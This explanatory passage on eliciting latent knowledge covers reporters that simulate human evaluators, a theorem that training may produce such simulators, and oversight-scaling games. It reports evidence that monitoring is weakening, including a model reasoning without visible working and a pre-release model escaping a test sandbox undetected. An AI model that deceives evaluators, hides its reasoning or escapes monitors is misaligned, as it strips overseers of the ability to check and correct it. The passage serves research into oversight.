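Christiano and colleagues ask how far beyond human understanding a reporter would have to go to pass human checks. They raise this while discussing the telltale pattern described earlier, in which a human-simulating reporter's answers too rarely report tampering and real protection together. Developers could penalise that pattern in training.

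To avoid exposure, a bad reporter has to know where people's expectations are wrong, and in which direction. In the example of repeated memory access, a person gives such plans a 2% chance of producing a safe-looking diamond, while the predictor gives them 50%. The reporter could find such errors by running the predictor on many similar plans. But if the predictor is enormous, this might take more computation than translating honestly, in which case a penalty for slow answers would favour honesty.

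Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could use an intermediate model much smaller than the predictor. If a person's picture of the world has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10^12 × N. Where the intermediate model's answer differs from the person's, the person is probably wrong. The reporter can use the intermediate model many times and still need far less computation than translation would.

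A reader of the report objected that a model of size 2N would miss most of what the predictor knows. It might understand the memory trick but not a much stranger attack. On plans that used the stranger attack, the cheating reporter would fail the consistency check and the truthful one would pass, so developers could weight the check heavily enough that training would favor the truthful reporter.

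A defender of the example answered that the cheating reporter would do only slightly worse on consistency, and would make up for it by being faster or simpler. The reader asked why the difference would be slight when the predictor was so much larger. The defender replied that the predictor is not that much better at prediction than the intermediate model. The defender added that even rough information about where people go wrong would remove most of the suspicious pattern, and that a slightly better model would probably also detect the largest human errors. Neither side had measurements, but both agreed that a very heavy consistency penalty could backfire, since people are also wrong about which patterns are suspicious.

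The defender and the reader disagree about how much each increase in size adds to what a model can predict. If the defender is right, most of the disagreements between people and a huge predictor would already appear with a model slightly beyond human level. Later growth would add few disagreements, but these would be hard to detect and could still involve a way to rob the vault. If the reader is right, disagreements would keep accumulating, and consistency checks would keep finding them. Either way, a reporter that knows a little more than people could be especially hard to tell from a truthful one.

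The reader also described a reporter that answers from the intermediate model when that model fully understands the question, and otherwise translates the predictor's conclusions. This reporter would not be strictly truthful, but the reader thought it would be acceptable because it would use the predictor's conclusions exactly when doing so mattered.

### A theorem with no term for the size of the gap

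*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, uses causal influence diagrams to describe the problem. These are networks of variables in which arrows show influence and special symbols mark an AI's decisions and its training reward. In the paper's weather example, sunshine (Y) influences the measurements in a report. The AI sees the measurements and a question, then chooses an answer (D). The developers don't observe the sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the reward.

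The theorem uses four definitions, simplified here:

- A *shift* is any change in the probabilities that govern the situation, such as a move to a hotter country.
- An AI is *robustly capable* on a set of shifts if it gives the answers that earn the most reward under each of them.
- An answer is *honest* if it is the one the AI considers most probable.
- An *evaluation simulator* gives whatever answer the evaluator believes.

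Let E be the evaluator's best guess about Y, and let the reward be 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes under any shift used in training but does make mistakes under some other shift. Suppose also that training is indifferent between robustly capable AIs, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them. Then training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

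The proof compares two goals an AI might learn, which are to give the most probable true answer and to match E. Under the training shifts, E is always the most probable true answer, so both goals produce the same behaviour and reward. An AI that has learned to match E is therefore robustly capable in training, and an indifferent training method may produce it. Under the shift where the evaluator is mistaken, that AI gives the mistaken answer.

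The paper assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it does not address ontology mismatch. It also assumes that the AI is never wrong about its own observations, that every question clearly refers to one variable, and that answers give a single value instead of probabilities. Finally, it assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, which it calls overly optimistic. The paper's other main theorem, about evaluators whose mistakes an AI can learn to predict, also requires that the AI's answers affect nothing except its reward. That would not be true of the SmartVault if people used the answers to decide which plans to carry out.

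The theorem applies regardless of the size of the knowledge gap, because a single shift that leads the evaluator to make a mistake is enough. The two reporters could disagree on 40% of questions or on one in a million. The theorem stops applying only if the evaluator would be right under every shift, in which case a simulator's answers would always be right too.

A small gap therefore can't guarantee a truthful reporter if training doesn't favor truthful reporters over simulators. But the theorem doesn't contradict the weaker claim that a simulator does little harm while disagreements are rare, because it shows only that training *may* produce a simulator, not how often that simulator would be wrong. However, the vault's search for good-looking plans changes which cases the reporter faces, and this shift can make rare mistakes common.

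Another of the paper's results is more encouraging. The paper proves that if an AI's observations are enough to settle a question, then above some level of capability its best guess will always be correct. A truthful reporter's own mistakes on such questions would therefore disappear as its model improved, and accurate labels would stop penalising it. For example, a football referee might overrule linesmen who are always right about offside because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes. This is an honest mistake, and a more capable referee would learn to trust them. But if the linesmen were wrong 1% of the time and the referee had no other evidence, he would still make some mistakes however capable he became.

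### Oversight as the skill gap widens

The theorem leaves open how quickly oversight gets worse in practice. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games between language models in which a "Guard" oversees a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. In one game, the Houdini hides a harmful function in a computer program and the Guard has to notice that something is wrong.

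They rated each model in both roles with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They fitted curves to this comparison and used them to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The calculation allows for oversight in stages, in which each model that has passed oversight helps to oversee a stronger one.

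| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Success rate with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate: a judge hears two debaters and picks the right answer | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia: villagers try to identify a secret killer | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code: an auditor looks for hidden functions in programs | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
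| Wargames: a monitor tries to prevent an AI's escape in a role-play | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly change | 9.4% |

Success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Debate has the highest rate by a wide margin, but about 52% is far below the standards for aircraft and nuclear reactors that Engels and colleagues mention for comparison.

They also show why dividing a large gap into small steps may not be enough: each smaller step is more likely to succeed, but every step has to. In one of their examples, the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game, and each point of general ability adds a point to a model's rating in either role. With a single step, their formula gives a 15% chance of success. With two steps, each has a 43% chance, so both succeed about 18% of the time. With four steps, each has a 61%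 chance, but all four succeed only 14% of the time.

This is discouraging for bootstrapping, but the gap in these games is in skill, and a Houdini is actively trying to win, while a human-simulating reporter need not be. The programming game is also weaker evidence that checks fail than its 10% success rate suggests. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder for the Guard to detect. The backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

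The fitted curves also allow for tasks where extra ability eventually stops helping. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are. Oversight would be much easier if the overseer's task were like this, because even a weak overseer could do it perfectly.

### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

Mathematics comes close to that ideal when a model writes its proofs in a formal language, because a computer can then check every step. The overseers can know that the theorem is true even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

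This is like the bottom row of the table, where the model knows far more than its overseers did at first, but they can reliably settle the matter by checking. The overseers still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is much less work than checking the argument.

A proof checker can't determine which step of a proof contains the important idea or whether the method will solve other problems. Other fields may have no checker at all. A laboratory can test an AI's prediction of a protein's shape, but biologists have to judge the AI's explanation of why the protein folds that way, and they may accept a wrong explanation that sounds familiar. A forecast that a new hospital policy will save lives over the next decade is even harder to check, because the result arrives late and many other things affect it. Bootstrapping also requires that people can check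 alignment research written by AI and that models don't start to misreport strategically before they become useful.

Some checks that people rely on outside mathematics seem to be getting weaker. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some have weakened faster than they expected.

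One of those properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The report puts the equivalent for the models tested before it at about six minutes at most.

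This shows how much thinking a model can now do where nobody can read it. It doesn't show that the model knows more than its overseers, since students can solve the same problems. An overseer who would once have found the crucial step in the model's written reasoning may now have to work it out independently, which would lower c on hard questions. Hidden reasoning also makes a good reporter more valuable, because the network's knowledge may not appear anywhere else.

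Another test measured how well a monitor detects misbehaviour when it sees only a model's actions. Researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of rounds, so it escaped undetected in at most about 16% of all rounds. A newer model, which AISI does not identify, had a rate of 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

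None of these tests measures d or c for a reporter. Even a large knowledge gap may do little harm when a proof checker can settle the question. But nobody seems to know how large the gap is on questions that only human judgment can check, and the evidence from monitoring suggests that it may be getting harder to find out.

### What might warn overseers that they have passed the limit

Overseers can't measure the disagreement rate directly, because they don't know what a truthful reporter would answer. But they can measure how often careful checks overturn people's first answers. In the illustration, this rate rises to 12% and then stays there while d keeps rising to 40%. A rate that stops rising could therefore mean that the model has begun to learn things the checks can't reach, or that it has stopped learning anything relevant.

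The predictor's forecasts could help distinguish these possibilities, since developers can compare them with what the sensors later record. If the forecasts keep improving while checks overturn no more answers than before, the overseers should suspect they are missing something. They can't be sure, because the model might only be getting better at predicting trivial details, such as how shadows move across the vault.

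Developers could also track the ratio of the computation their AI assistants need to explain a fixed sample of the predictor's forecasts to the computation used to train the predictor. A steady rise would suggest that gradient descent was outpacing assisted science. This might warn the overseers before they became completely unable to understand the forecasts, provided that the explanations were correct and not merely convincing.

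A failure that later came to light would be stronger evidence, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

These measurements might all fail to detect a change in which reporter is simpler, because a truthful reporter and an upgraded simulator could agree on every question that people can check. One possible test is to train the reporter many times from random starting values and compare the answers to questions that nobody can check. If translation and simulation were almost equally simple, some runs might produce one and some the other, much as chance determined whether the probes in the earlier experiment learned Alice's wrong answers about companies. The reporters would then disagree. Once simulation had become clearly simpler, every run would produce a simulator and the answers would agree again, so developers who began testing too late could mistake that agreement for reliability.
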